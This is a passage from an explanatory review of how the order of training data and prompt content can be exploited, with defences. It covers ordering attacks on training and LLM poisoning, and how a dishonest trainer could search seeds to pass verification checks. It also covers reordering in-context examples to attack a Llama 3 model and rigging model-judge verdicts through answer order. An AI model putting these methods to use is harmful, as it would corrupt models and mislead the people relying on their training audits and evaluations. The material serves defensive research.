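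Two follow-ups apply the idea to other kinds of training. *BadSampler* (2024) applies it to *federated learning*, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only the resulting updates. A malicious participant manipulates how their computer samples and orders clean data, so there are no poisoned examples to find. *Game of Threads* uses the operating system to attack training in which several threads of a program work at their own pace.

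Nobody seems to have independently replicated the main accuracy results from 2021 or published a failure to replicate them. Li and colleagues used a different ranking, network and dataset, so the small effect they found neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier figures. The control with replayed data in random order would take little compute on today's hardware.

There also seems to be no published test of a hostile training order on a large language model. Research on poisoning these models usually assumes an attacker who doesn't control the training order. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, the attacker can insert documents but can't choose where they appear in training. The nearest test, in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026), concerns models that update their weights during a conversation. A series of hostile queries worked best in its original order,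 but this was also true when the weights stayed fixed.

The 2021 method wouldn't transfer directly to pretraining. Its black-box attacker needs a first epoch to collect and rank the data, and pretraining may last only one. The attacker would have to know the data in advance or hold back a large amount of it while sorting. Language models also train on very large batches, so batches differ less from one another, which limits an attacker who can only reorder whole batches.

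Regrouping could still be a threat, because it removes that averaging. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' curriculum experiments, where sorting the text didn't cause anything like the collapse seen in the image networks. But they were looking for orders that help training, and they sorted by fixed properties of the text rather than by the model's changing loss. Fine-tuning may be an easier target, because it often uses a small dataset for several epochs, which would give an attacker time to watch the training before attacking.

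## How can a training pipeline be protected against a malicious order?

A training program usually sets the order of its examples in several steps, and an attacker can interfere at any of them. The program gives a number called the *seed* to a *pseudorandom number generator*, a formula that turns it into a long series of random-looking numbers. The program numbers the examples, say from 1 to 50,000, and uses the series to shuffle the list of numbers. The data loader then fetches the examples from storage in the shuffled order, groups them into batches and passes them to the network.

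### Seeds and generators

Anyone who knows the seed and the formula can compute the whole order in advance. Prabhu and colleagues surveyed how common machine-learning software chooses a seed when the user doesn't supply one. PyTorch normally takes its seed from the operating system's store of physical randomness, but on 32-bit Windows it uses the system time. Keras always uses the text "global_seed", and the version of Keras built for TensorFlow draws from only a billion values. JAX has no default, so its safety depends on how well the user chooses the seed.

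A seed taken from a clock is easy to guess. If the clock counts in microseconds and an attacker knows the ten-second window in which the program started, there are only ten million candidates. Guessing the seed lets the attacker predict the order of the data, which mainly helps someone who can also insert data and wants to know where each item will land. To steer training through the seed alone, an attacker has to choose the seed, for instance by trying many and keeping the one that gives the most useful order.

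Few of these frameworks test whether their random numbers follow the right distribution. Most check only that the same seed gives the same output, or that values fall within the expected range. Even a generator that passes statistical tests can still be unsafe. Dahiya and colleagues altered one bit in every 64 that a generator produced, and it still passed the standard randomness tests of NIST, the US standards agency. The change could make estimates of a model's robustness wrong by a factor of up to 81. Their attack targeted random noise, not the order of examples.

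Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, a tool that replaces weak random functions in PyTorch while a program runs. A code-analysis tool first finds every function that uses random numbers, directly or indirectly. The engineer then imports RNGGuard before any other library. Python keeps one copy of each imported library in memory, so RNGGuard can swap the functions in that copy, and the rest of the program uses the replacements. In static mode, RNGGuard gives any call without its own generator a new one, with a seed from the operating system. In dynamic mode, it tests the numbers in samples of 100 and warns if chance would produce such an uneven sample less than 1% of the time.

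Static mode made individual random functions 46–112% slower. The time to train a small image network for one epoch rose from 15 seconds to 22 in static mode and 132 in dynamic mode. Protecting only the order would probably slow training much less, because the program needs just one shuffle per epoch. Even in dynamic mode, shuffling 1,000 items took about half a millisecond.

The dynamic tests are poorly suited to catching a malicious order because they check how often each value occurs, not where it appears. A random shuffle contains every example number exactly once, and so does a list that an attacker has sorted by loss. Even a stretch of 100 numbers from the sorted list would look normal, since an example's number is usually unrelated to its loss.

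### When a later component changes the order

A reliable random number generator doesn't help if the attacker reorders the examples after it runs. Shumailov and colleagues point out that the attack code could be in the part of the pipeline that fetches batches ahead of time. The generator would then produce a random order and pass every test, while the attacker rearranged the examples before they reached the network. A malicious disk could do the same by returning example 12 when the program requests example 4,817, and the program would log a random order that the network never received.

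A *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint of a file that changes unpredictably if anyone alters a single bit, can expose this substitution. Before training, the developer records the hash of every example next to its number. During training, the program hashes each example just before using it and compares the result with the record. This check has to come after the last component the developer doesn't trust.

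In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Berghoff (2020) proposed a fuller record. It contains the training method, a hash of each example, the numbers of the examples used at each step, and saved copies of the network, called *checkpoints*. A *hash tree* combines these into one hash, which the developer signs so that nobody can change the record later without detection. An inspector can then repeat the training between two checkpoints and see whether the result matches the later one.

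Repeating everything would cost as much as the original training, so the inspector can check a random sample. If an attacker has tampered with *a* of the *m* stretches between checkpoints, and the inspector checks *v* of them, the chance of missing the attack is about

e^(−a × v / m)

Suppose there are 2,500 stretches and the inspector checks 50 at random. An attacker who tampers with five of them goes undetected about 90% of the time. One who tampers with 25, equivalent to one epoch in a hundred, goes undetected about 61% of the time, and one who tampers with 250 does so less than 1% of the time. Random checks are therefore likely to miss brief attacks. The attack on group fairness needed only one epoch near the end of training, so an inspector should always check the last stretches as well as a random sample.

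Berghoff's record shows which order the network trained on, but it doesn't require that order to be random. A trainer who chose a malicious order could record it truthfully and pass the inspection.

### Deriving the order from the data

To close that gap, the rules have to take the choice of order away from the trainer. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a way for a company to show an inspector which data it used, in which the data themselves determine the order:

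1. The trainer hashes every example, joins the hashes together, adds a 32-bit number of their own choice and hashes the result. This final hash is the seed.
2. Public formulas turn the seed into the network's starting parameters and a random order of the examples. The last examples in that order stay out of training and form a validation set.
3. The trainer uses the remaining examples in that order and saves a checkpoint at least twice per epoch.
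4. The inspector receives the data, code and checkpoints, recomputes the seed, and checks that the starting parameters follow from it.
5. For each checkpoint, the inspector tests whether the network had just trained on the examples that the order assigns to the preceding stretch.

Changing one character in one example produces a different seed and an unrelated order. A trainer who has found a harmful order can therefore make the formula produce it only by changing the data through trial and error.

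The last step relies on a brief kind of memory. Just after training on an example, a network predicts it better than similar text it hasn't seen, and this advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure it as

memorisation = average loss on the validation set − loss on the example

The inspector calculates how much this figure rises between two checkpoints. The rise will usually be above the median for the whole training set if the network trained on an example in that stretch, but only about half the time if the claimed order is false. If 65 of 100 sampled examples are above the median, that is good evidence that the network trained on those examples in that stretch, because chance alone would give 65 or more about 0.2% of the time.

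Choi and colleagues tested the idea on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, just under one full pass through the dataset, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates. On average, memorisation of each stretch of text was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. A run with a different random order confirmed that this pattern depends on the order of the training data. The pattern was clearer in a model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million.

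The inspector needs only a small sample of the data. For each stretch of training, the inspector calculates four sets of losses, each on a sample 1% the size of the stretch. Calculating the loss on an example takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so the inspection takes 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3%, of the computation used for training. Retraining any suspicious stretches takes additional computation.

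### What the trainer can still do

The 32-bit seed lets a trainer run several experiments on the same data, but it also lets a dishonest trainer choose from about 4.3 billion orders. The trainer can see which order each seed produces without training a network. Suppose 10% of the examples concern one group of people, and the trainer wants as few of them as possible among the last 1,000 examples. A random order would put about 100 there. A search through a million seeds would typically find an order with only about 58, and that order would pass every check. The seed still limits the manipulation, because a trainer who could choose any order could reduce the count to zero.

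The memory test also can't verify the order within a stretch. In the GPT-2 run, a trainer could have sorted the examples by loss within each stretch of 1,000 updates. Repeating the stretch in the claimed order might expose this, because the resulting parameters should differ. But the main experiments tested whether the inspector could detect extra data, missing data and fake checkpoints, not a changed order within a stretch.

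The test is weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low and the network memorises less. This is a drawback if the attacker has targeted the last batches, though the low learning rate also limits how much those batches can change the network.

The method requires hashing the complete dataset before training begins, so it doesn't cover online learning, in which examples arrive one by one, or reinforcement learning, in which the model's own actions generate its training data. If data arrive in large instalments, the trainer can derive a new seed from each.

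### What later methods have fixed

One way to stop a trainer from searching for a useful seed is to take away the choice. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) derives the seed from earlier entries in a public blockchain and the trainer's identity. Someone who can register under many identities might still be able to try several seeds. *OVIG* (2026) describes a system that fixes the order and seeds publicly before training, so a committee can rebuild any batch and repeat the step. This prevents later changes, but whoever sets the order could still search for a useful one beforehand.

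The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) commits the trainer to a dataset, then draws the batches using a shared seed so that the inspector can recompute them. If someone else supplies the seed after the trainer has committed to the data, the trainer can't search for a combination of the two that produces a malicious order. The trainer also produces a cryptographic proof that each step followed the rules. Such proofs can keep the data private, but they take a lot of computation. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), the zkDL system can produce a proof within tens of seconds for a network of 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The fine-tuning system reduces the work by training and proving only a small subset of the parameters.

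*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that uses fewer computing resources and checks individual updates. At every update, the program records a hash of the batch and compact fingerprints of the parameters before and after. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can later swap two records without being noticed. The program calculates whether to replay an update only after recording it, so the trainer can't behave honestly just for the checks. For a model with 2 billion parameters, replaying about 1% of updates made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

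Recording every update makes it possible to check what happens within each stretch of training. If the trainer records false batches for 100 updates, the program has a 63% chance of replaying at least one of them, and for 500 updates the chance is over 99%. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the method also reliably detected undeclared extra data, which the memory test can't do. In principle it could cover online and reinforcement learning, because it can record batches that aren't known in advance, but Liu and Sharma tested it only on ordinary language-model training.

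Their practical version relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and a trainer who tampered with that program could forge the record. The method also doesn't require a random order. An inspector could add that requirement by comparing each recorded batch with the batch that an independently chosen seed would produce at that step. The same comparison would help an honest developer detect reordering by a malicious disk, because the record covers the data that actually reached the training step.

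### Making a hostile order less effective

A developer who only wants to guard against a compromised component has simpler options. The most direct is to shuffle the data again after they pass through that component. Shuffling earlier isn't enough, because the attacker can reorder the data afterward. When Shumailov and colleagues let the program draw fresh data every epoch, regrouping individual examples after the program's own shuffle still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to 11–35%.

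If the whole dataset fits in memory, a final shuffle there removes the attacker's order completely. With a larger dataset, the program can keep, say, 10,000 examples in memory and draw each batch at random from those. This breaks up batches of similar examples, but anything the attacker placed near the end of an epoch will still come near the end.

Larger batches help against some attacks but not others. Going from 32 to 128 randomly mixed examples halves the spread of the batch averages, so an attacker has less variation to exploit. The same increase also weakened backdoors in most of Shumailov and colleagues' tests. The success rate of their best image backdoor fell from 91% to 69%. For a text classifier backdoor triggered by 50 commas, it fell from 69% to 5%, but the larger batches also lowered the classifier's accuracy under normal training by about ten percentage points.

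Larger batches can make a regrouping attack more damaging, because the attacker fills the whole batch with similar examples. With fresh data in every epoch, networks trained under this attack reached 57–62% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with batches of 32, but only 13–17% with batches of 128.

A lower learning rate shrinks the order-dependent term but slows training. In the one-parameter model, putting all 100 examples of target −1 first moves the parameter to 0.40 at a learning rate of 0.01, but only to 0.009 at a rate of 0.001. The protection is weaker if the attacker repeats the order for many epochs. The parameter's value at the end of each epoch then settles at about 0.05, compared with 0.46 at the higher rate. Learning the same amount at the lower rate would take about ten times as many updates.

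Replaying old data limits how far a run of unusual examples can push the network. If half of every batch is a random sample of the whole dataset, the attacker can bias each batch's gradient only half as much. The sample has to come from a copy of the dataset that the attacker doesn't control. Replay also means that the network trains on some examples more than once. Research on catastrophic forgetting supports the general idea, but it concerned new kinds of data, not a hostile order.

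The developer could also train several models on different orders and either average their predictions or take a majority vote. With three models, two normal ones can outvote one trained on a hostile order. A large disagreement between the models would also warn the developer that something had gone wrong. Training three models takes three times as much compute, and the defense fails if the same compromised component sets the order for all three.

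### Checking the batches for patterns

In a random order, neighbouring batches should be no more alike than distant ones. The developer can test this by calculating a property of each batch, such as its average loss or the share of examples from one class, and measuring the correlation between successive batches. Loss falls during training, so the developer must subtract that trend before measuring the correlation in loss.

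With 500 batches in random order, the correlation between the losses of consecutive batches would fall outside ±0.13 less than 1% of the time. Sorting the batches from low loss to high would bring it close to 1, while the oscillating attacks, which alternate between high and low loss, would bring it close to −1. Regrouping examples by loss leaves another clue, because the average losses of sorted batches of 32 vary more than five times as much as those of random batches.

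A similar check would expose the hostile order in the earlier group fairness example. In that order, the last 800 of the 1,000 women include only 200 of the 400 high earners. In a random order, they would include about 320, and almost always between 300 and 340.

These checks need very little computation, but the developer has to guess which property of the order the attacker is using. An attacker who knows the test can choose an order that stays within its limits, though this weakens the attack. The developer also has to run the test on the batches that reach the network, because the loader's log may be false.

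| Defence | What it stops | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNGGuard | Weak seeds and generators, but not later reordering | Epoch took 47% longer in static mode | Tested on PyTorch, not against reordering |
| Hashing each example before use | Storage that returns the wrong example | One hash per example | Follows from how hashes work |
| Seed derived from the data | A freely chosen order, apart from seed search and changes within a stretch | About 1.3% of training, plus any retraining | GPT-2 and Pythia models |
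| Record of every update | False claims about which batch came when | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Models up to 2 billion parameters |
| Final shuffle in memory | All reordering if the dataset fits, otherwise only local sorting | Memory | Follows from the method |
| Larger batches | Some backdoors, but not regrouping | Can reduce accuracy | Mixed results in attack experiments |
| Lower learning rate | Part of any order effect | More updates | Theory and simple models |
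| Replaying old data | Part of the effect of one-sided runs | Extra storage and training | Research on forgetting, not attacks |
| Several models on different orders | A hostile order that affects only a minority | One full training run per model | Reasoning only |
| Correlation and group checks | Crude sorting by a property the developer checks | Very little computation | Calculation only |

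## How much does the order of a prompt sway a language model, and can this be removed?

After training, a language model's parameters stay fixed, so the order of training batches no longer matters. However, the model's answers can still depend on the order of the *prompt*, the text it reads before answering. A prompt may contain search results, witness statements or rival answers to one question, and whoever assembles it decides which comes first. *Position bias* is a model's tendency to weigh or choose an item based on its position in the prompt.

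### Asch's adjectives as a test for chatbots

Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted Asch's lists of adjectives to test GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each of 200 pairs of job candidates, both were described with the same six adjectives, three good and three bad, but one description began with the good ones and the other with the bad ones.

When both candidates appeared in one prompt, GPT-4o chose the one whose good traits came first in 65.5% of pairs and the other in 31%. Gemini chose each equally often. Claude always refused to choose, saying that the two candidates had the same characteristics.

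Hämäläinen then had the models rate each candidate separately from 1 to 5:

| Model | Higher rating with good traits first | Higher rating with good traits last | Equal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

GPT-4o therefore showed primacy when it compared candidates and recency when it rated them one at a time. Asch's listeners, who also heard one description at a time, showed primacy, so the models weren't simply reproducing the human effect. A five-point scale hides small shifts, so order may have had an effect even where the ratings were equal.

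### Evidence that arrives piece by piece

Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave language models a few points on an unknown curve and asked them to predict the rest. They compared the models with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that keeps a probability distribution over possible curves and updates it by Bayes' rule. The models and the Gaussian process received the same points one after another, with the most informative first, the least informative first, or in random order.

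The Gaussian process ended in the same state whatever the order, but the language models, from the Llama, GPT and Qwen families, could end with different predictions. Their confidence also dipped before it recovered, although each new point can only reduce the number of curves that fit. When the least informative points came first, the dip came later, and the models stayed confident for longer in a guess they had revised poorly. Lei and Cooper had the models answer without writing out their reasoning, which may have made them more sensitive to order.

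Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe this kind of updating with a formula of the same form as Grether's rule. A model starts with its own opinion about the answer to a problem, then receives a message proposing an answer. In arithmetic tests, nine open-weight models gave their initial opinion a weight of only 0.20 to 0.65, while a Bayesian would give it a weight of 1. Like base-rate neglect in humans, this underweighting predicts recency, meaning that later messages have more influence. Swapping two messages should change the log-odds by the difference between their strengths, multiplied by 1 minus the weight on the earlier opinion.

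Kawada and Kellis tested this by giving each model two messages in both orders. Later messages counted for more, but the effect was weaker than the formula predicted. The measured multiplier was between 0.08 and 0.44, compared with a predicted 0.47 to 0.91 on the same problems. For the opposed signals A and B used earlier, which triple the odds or divide them by three, a multiplier of 0.08 would put the final beliefs from the two orders at roughly 48% and 52%. A multiplier of 0.44 would put them at 38% and 62%. Repeating a message had little further effect on the models, so repetition would help a manipulator less than it does against a conservative Bayesian.

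The order of questions can matter as well. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked models how likely it was that a hospital worker who had performed surgery was the doctor and not the nurse. When they first asked how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 100% in all 210 sessions. When they asked about those rates last, its median answer was 95%. The order of questions affected Claude and GPT-4o more than it affected people. But this isn't purely an order effect, because the model's answer to an earlier question stays in the conversation and becomes additional evidence.

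### How large is the effect in recent models?

Most of the models described so far are small or old. The clearest comparison across generations of models comes from *model judges*, language models that decide which of two answers is better. Developers use them to compare systems without paying people to read thousands of answers.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs and measured the share of each model's verdicts that changed. They then subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt again. After this correction, swapping changed 37 in 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for GPT-4o, and at most 6 for each of five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

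Position bias reappears in a new kind of judge, the *typed decision model*, which gives a probability for each allowed answer. It writes no text, so it is much cheaper to run. All eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested showed position bias, with up to 24 in 100 verdicts changing. Two of them were built on Qwen3.8-27B, which showed little position bias as an ordinary judge. The cause could be the extra training, the format of the request or the lack of a written explanation, but the experiment didn't isolate their effects.

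Results for probability estimates are similar. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models ten experimental results relevant to a biological hypothesis. One result strongly supported the hypothesis and the other nine were neutral. The strong result came first, fourth, seventh or last. Putting it first lowered the odds Claude Opus 5 gave the hypothesis by about 6% compared with the later positions, which is 1.5 percentage points for a belief near 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear difference.

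For comparison, if a person followed Grether's rule with a prior weight of 0.88, the average that Benjamin and colleagues report, and treated each neutral result as an update, the first result would keep less than a third of its effect by the end. The two frontier models come much closer to the Bayesian standard, at least when only one item matters. Igoe and colleagues didn't use this test to arrange strong evidence on both sides, which would give a manipulator more opportunity to exploit the order.

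Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured how accuracy changes with the place of the correct information. In one test they moved the correct option from A to D in a large set of multiple-choice questions. In another they hid the one useful document among 19 irrelevant ones. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst positions in English, with the models' extended reasoning turned off:

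| Model | Options, immediate answer | Options, asked to think step by step | Twenty documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

In an earlier study, GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points when the useful document was in the middle. The remaining gaps for documents may be partly chance. The tests used 500 questions per language, so 2.1 points is about ten questions, and some gap between the best and worst of five scores is expected. Option A always came first in the multiple-choice test, so the test also can't distinguish a preference for the first option from a preference for the letter A.

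The improvement isn't uniform. When Li and colleagues asked the multiple-choice questions in Chinese, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points, even with step-by-step thinking. Adding five sample questions with their answers raised DeepSeek-V3.2's gap from 1.6 to 10.1 points in English. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct letters in such examples may be unevenly distributed. The increase comes from the examples' content, since the experiment didn't vary their order.

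In logic problems, the order of the premises shouldn't affect the conclusion. But according to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), performance fell by over 30% in 2024 experiments when the premises weren't in the order in which the reasoning uses them. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), an older model, Code Llama 13B, went from 0% to about 80% on one type of inference when the more specific premise came first. Newer models are less sensitive to order. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), reshuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points, though also rewording them lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by another 9 to 11 points.

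But order affects even models trained to reason at length. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that clause order significantly affected performance on every type of puzzle tested. Shuffling the clauses helped with one type, apparently because it broke up runs of related clauses that had suggested a wrong structure.

Average accuracy can also stay stable while many individual answers change. In the competence study, adding irrelevant statements to problems barely changed GPT-5-mini's accuracy, yet 14.8% of its answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right. If reordering has a similar effect, someone who picks the order separately for each question could cause many more errors than one would expect from the average.

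### Why position matters to a language model

Most current language models are transformers, in which a mechanism called *attention* lets each token draw information from others. A *causal mask* restricts attention to earlier tokens, because the model is trained to predict the next token. If document A precedes document B, the model can use A when processing B, but not the reverse. Swapping the documents reverses this. Transformers also use *position encodings*, which mark each token's position.

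The causal mask gives early tokens an advantage, since every later token can attend to them. The first few tokens often receive a large share of the attention even when they carry little meaning, a pattern called an *attention sink*. The mask doesn't explain why models also use information at the end of a text well.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trace the two effects to different demands in the training data. Some text requires information from anywhere earlier, and some requires mainly what came just before. To separate these demands, they trained two GPT-2 models and a Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns:

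- In *free recall*, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. All three models learned this almost perfectly, but they tended to begin with the first items.
- In *running span*, the model had to repeat only the last few items, between one and seven. This produced recency.
- With both tasks together, the GPT-2 models remembered the beginning and end better than the middle. The Llama model still remembered nearly everything but began its recall from both ends of the list.

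Recency thus followed from what the training rewarded. Primacy is more surprising, because free recall rewards every position equally. Salvatore and colleagues trained two other networks on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and keeps a running summary, also showed primacy. T5, whose encoder can relate each item to those before and after it, was about equally likely to begin recall at any position. Disrupting the attention sinks in the transformers removed primacy and worsened free recall, but did not affect running span.

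These results suggest that one-way reading contributes to primacy, but they don't isolate the effect of the causal mask, because T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways, including its separate encoder and decoder. A cleaner test would train the same network with and without the mask.

Reading in one direction isn't enough to produce primacy either. In *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, Morita (2025) trained two networks to recognise numbers they had seen in a list. Both read from left to right, but one, called S4, remembered the earliest numbers best, while the other, an older design called an LSTM, remembered numbers at all positions about equally well.

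Primacy does not require attention either. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) examines a language model that has no attention and instead updates a running summary at every token. Older information fades from the summary, which favours recent items, but a small set of internal channels retains the earliest ones. Disabling these channels for the first item sharply reduced the model's recall of it, while disabling the same number of random channels made little difference.

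All these experiments measure memory, but a model may also retrieve all the evidence and still weigh it unevenly. Written reasoning may help partly because it lets a model restate the important items next to each other and compare them, whatever their original places. Li and colleagues examined 65 document questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with extended reasoning. In 38.4% of these cases, the version without it had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents.

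Written reasoning similarly weakened the effect of order in the experiment by Igoe and colleagues. For Qwen3, putting the strong result first raised the odds by about 17% when the model answered immediately and by about 5% when it reasoned first. Reasoning takes more time and computing power because the model writes many more tokens.

### Who could exploit position?

When a language model compares answers, their order can affect which one it rates higher. *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* (Wang and colleagues) was an early demonstration. By choosing the order of the answers, the researchers could make Vicuna-13B, a small open model, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions, with ChatGPT itself as the judge.

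The possible gain from being in the better position is now much smaller. If swapping the order changes 6 verdicts in 100, a system that always gets the better position wins at most three more comparisons per 100 than one placed at random. For one of the 2024 judges, swapping changed 37 verdicts in 100, so the gain could be 18 or 19. A few extra wins can still matter if two systems are almost equally good.

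The contestant also has to know which position the judge favours, which varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in both orders. It chose the same position both times in 795 cases, and in 794 of those it chose the second. GPT-4o-mini also strongly favoured the second summary. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which used a different task, GPT-4o-mini gave most of its verdicts to the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The contestant would therefore need to test the judge on similar material beforehand, just as an attacker on neural-network training needs a surrogate model.

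The person who runs the comparison, not the contestants, normally assembles the judge's prompt, and could favour one contestant by choosing the order of the answers without changing a word of either. An observer who saw only the answers and the verdicts would see no sign of this, so a credible evaluation has to publish the order or randomise it.

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer. A search program ranks these documents, so someone who supplies one usually can't choose its place. The supplier could rewrite the document to rank higher, but that changes the evidence as well as the order. The operator of the search program can control the order directly. A high place may influence the model more when the list is long. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models chose earlier options more often as the number of options grew, although the correct answers were evenly spread.

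The 20-document test by Li and colleagues suggests that the operator would gain little from reordering the documents given to a recent model when one has the answer and the rest are irrelevant. The test is weaker evidence about documents that contradict each other, which a manipulator would be more interested in arranging.

An attacker can also exploit the order of the worked examples in a prompt. Chen, Shen and colleagues, who developed a training method called PEARL, report that an attack on a Llama 3 model succeeded nearly 80% of the time just by reordering these examples. A company that offers a chatbot would find this hard to detect, since every example is genuine and correctly labelled. The model dates from 2024, so the result doesn't show how well the attack would work on current models.

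### Asking in more than one order

When a language model judges two answers, the simplest remedy for order effects is to ask it twice, swapping the answers the second time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method in which the evaluator accepts a verdict only if it stays the same after the swap, and otherwise records a tie. If the judge gives probabilities, the evaluator can average them instead. For example, if a judge gives an answer a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 55%, whichever order the evaluator tried first.

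Averaging a model's judgments over both orders of a pair removes position bias by construction, but doubles the cost. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid, 1,000 judgments by GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $5.20 instead of $2.60. For Jev, one of the typed decision models, the cost would rise from 4 cents to 8. Averaging changed the accuracy of the eight typed decision models by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. The gain is modest because a judge without position bias can still choose the wrong answer.

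An evaluator could save money by repeating only the cases where the judge is unsure. Across most of the irrelevant cues that Lukassen and colleagues tried, including position, 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) also investigates whether a simple classifier can use the judge's internal activity during the first reading to predict whether a swap would change the verdict.

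Order effects are harder to remove from longer lists, because the number of possible orders grows quickly. Three items have 6 orders, five have 120 and ten have over 3.6 million. Instead of testing every order, an evaluator can rotate the list so that each item appears once in every position, which takes only ten runs for ten items. Averaging these runs cancels a preference for particular positions, but not effects that depend on which items are next to each other. Averaging over random orders approximately cancels both. The remaining variation shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so 16 random orders leave about a quarter of the variation seen with a single order.

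A program can also make the output independent of the supplied order without any extra runs. It sorts the items alphabetically, or by another fixed rule, before the model reads them, so the model sees the same prompt however the items arrive. This stops someone who can only reorder the items, but the model still has its position bias. An item may benefit from its place in the sorted list, and its author may change the title to get a better place.

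The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends telling the model to ignore the order. This takes almost no effort, but it isn't reliable by itself. Every prompt in the experiment by Lukassen and colleagues included this instruction, and all eight typed decision models were still biased.

### Training against the worst order

Developers can also train a model to cope with different orders, for example by showing it the same problem in several random arrangements. According to *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), earlier researchers improved models' reasoning by training them on logically equivalent orders of the premises.

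Training a model on randomly ordered prompts minimizes its average loss across orders, which can leave it vulnerable to a manipulator who picks the worst order. Suppose a prompt has two possible orders. One version of a model has losses of 0.1 and 0.9 on them, and another has losses of 0.5 and 0.55. Training on random orders favors the first version because its average loss is 0.5, compared with 0.525 for the second. But a manipulator can cause a loss of 0.9 in the first version and only 0.55 in the second.

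PEARL trains for the worst case directly. It looks for the parameters that minimise

average over training prompts of (largest loss over all orders of the prompt's examples)

Trying every order at each step would take too long, so PEARL trains a second network to propose difficult orders. This network learns to order the examples so that the language model's loss is high, while the language model learns to answer well on those orders. Training alternates between the two networks, so the proposed orders get harder as the language model improves.

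The method needs extra computation only during training. Afterwards, the developer discards the second network, and the language model answers each prompt once, as before. Chen and colleagues report that the method made their models more resistant to reordering and also improved performance, including on prompts with many more examples than the models had trained on. The method doesn't guarantee this resistance, because the second network may fail to find the worst order, and a manipulator may use a kind of prompt that training didn't cover.

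### Hiding the order from the model

A guarantee is possible if the model never receives information about the order. A function has *permutation invariance* if it gives the same output for every order of the same inputs. Attention is already close to this, since its output is a weighted sum:

attention output = Σ (weight of token i × content of token i)

Attention computes a weighted sum over tokens, where each token's weight depends on how well it matches the token attending to it. As with adding log-odds, the order of the terms doesn't change the sum. Order affects a transformer through the causal mask and the position encodings, so a method that removes this effect has to change both.

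McIlroy-Young and colleagues did this in 2024 with *Set-Based Prompting*. The user marks which parts of the prompt form an unordered set, for example four documents. The method then works as follows:

1. It blocks attention between the documents, so that each one can draw only on itself and on any text before the set.
2. It numbers the tokens of every document from the same starting position, as if each document came first.
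3. It lets the text after the set, such as the question, draw on all the documents.

The model processes each document the same way regardless of its position. When it processes the question, it combines the documents through a sum, so reordering them can't change the answer, apart from tiny rounding differences. The words within each document keep their order.

The method works on an existing model without further training and needs no repeated runs. It saves some computation because tokens in different documents no longer interact. Although the model's training did not include prompts of this form, McIlroy-Young and colleagues found only a small effect on average accuracy.

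*Set-LLM* (2025) also changes the attention mask and the position encodings, but then trains the model further to adapt it to these changes. The paper proves that the output doesn't depend on the order, and reports accuracy similar to or better than the original model's at the same speed. However, the method requires additional training and access to the model's parameters. Someone who uses a model through a company's website can't apply either method.

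A permutation-invariant model can still have other biases. If the options are labelled A to D, moving the letters between options changes the options' content, which the invariance guarantee doesn't cover. The guarantee also doesn't cover items that arrive over several turns of a conversation, with an answer after each. There, a program can store the evidence outside the model in a form that doesn't depend on order, as *BaRe-Mem* does with its running sums.

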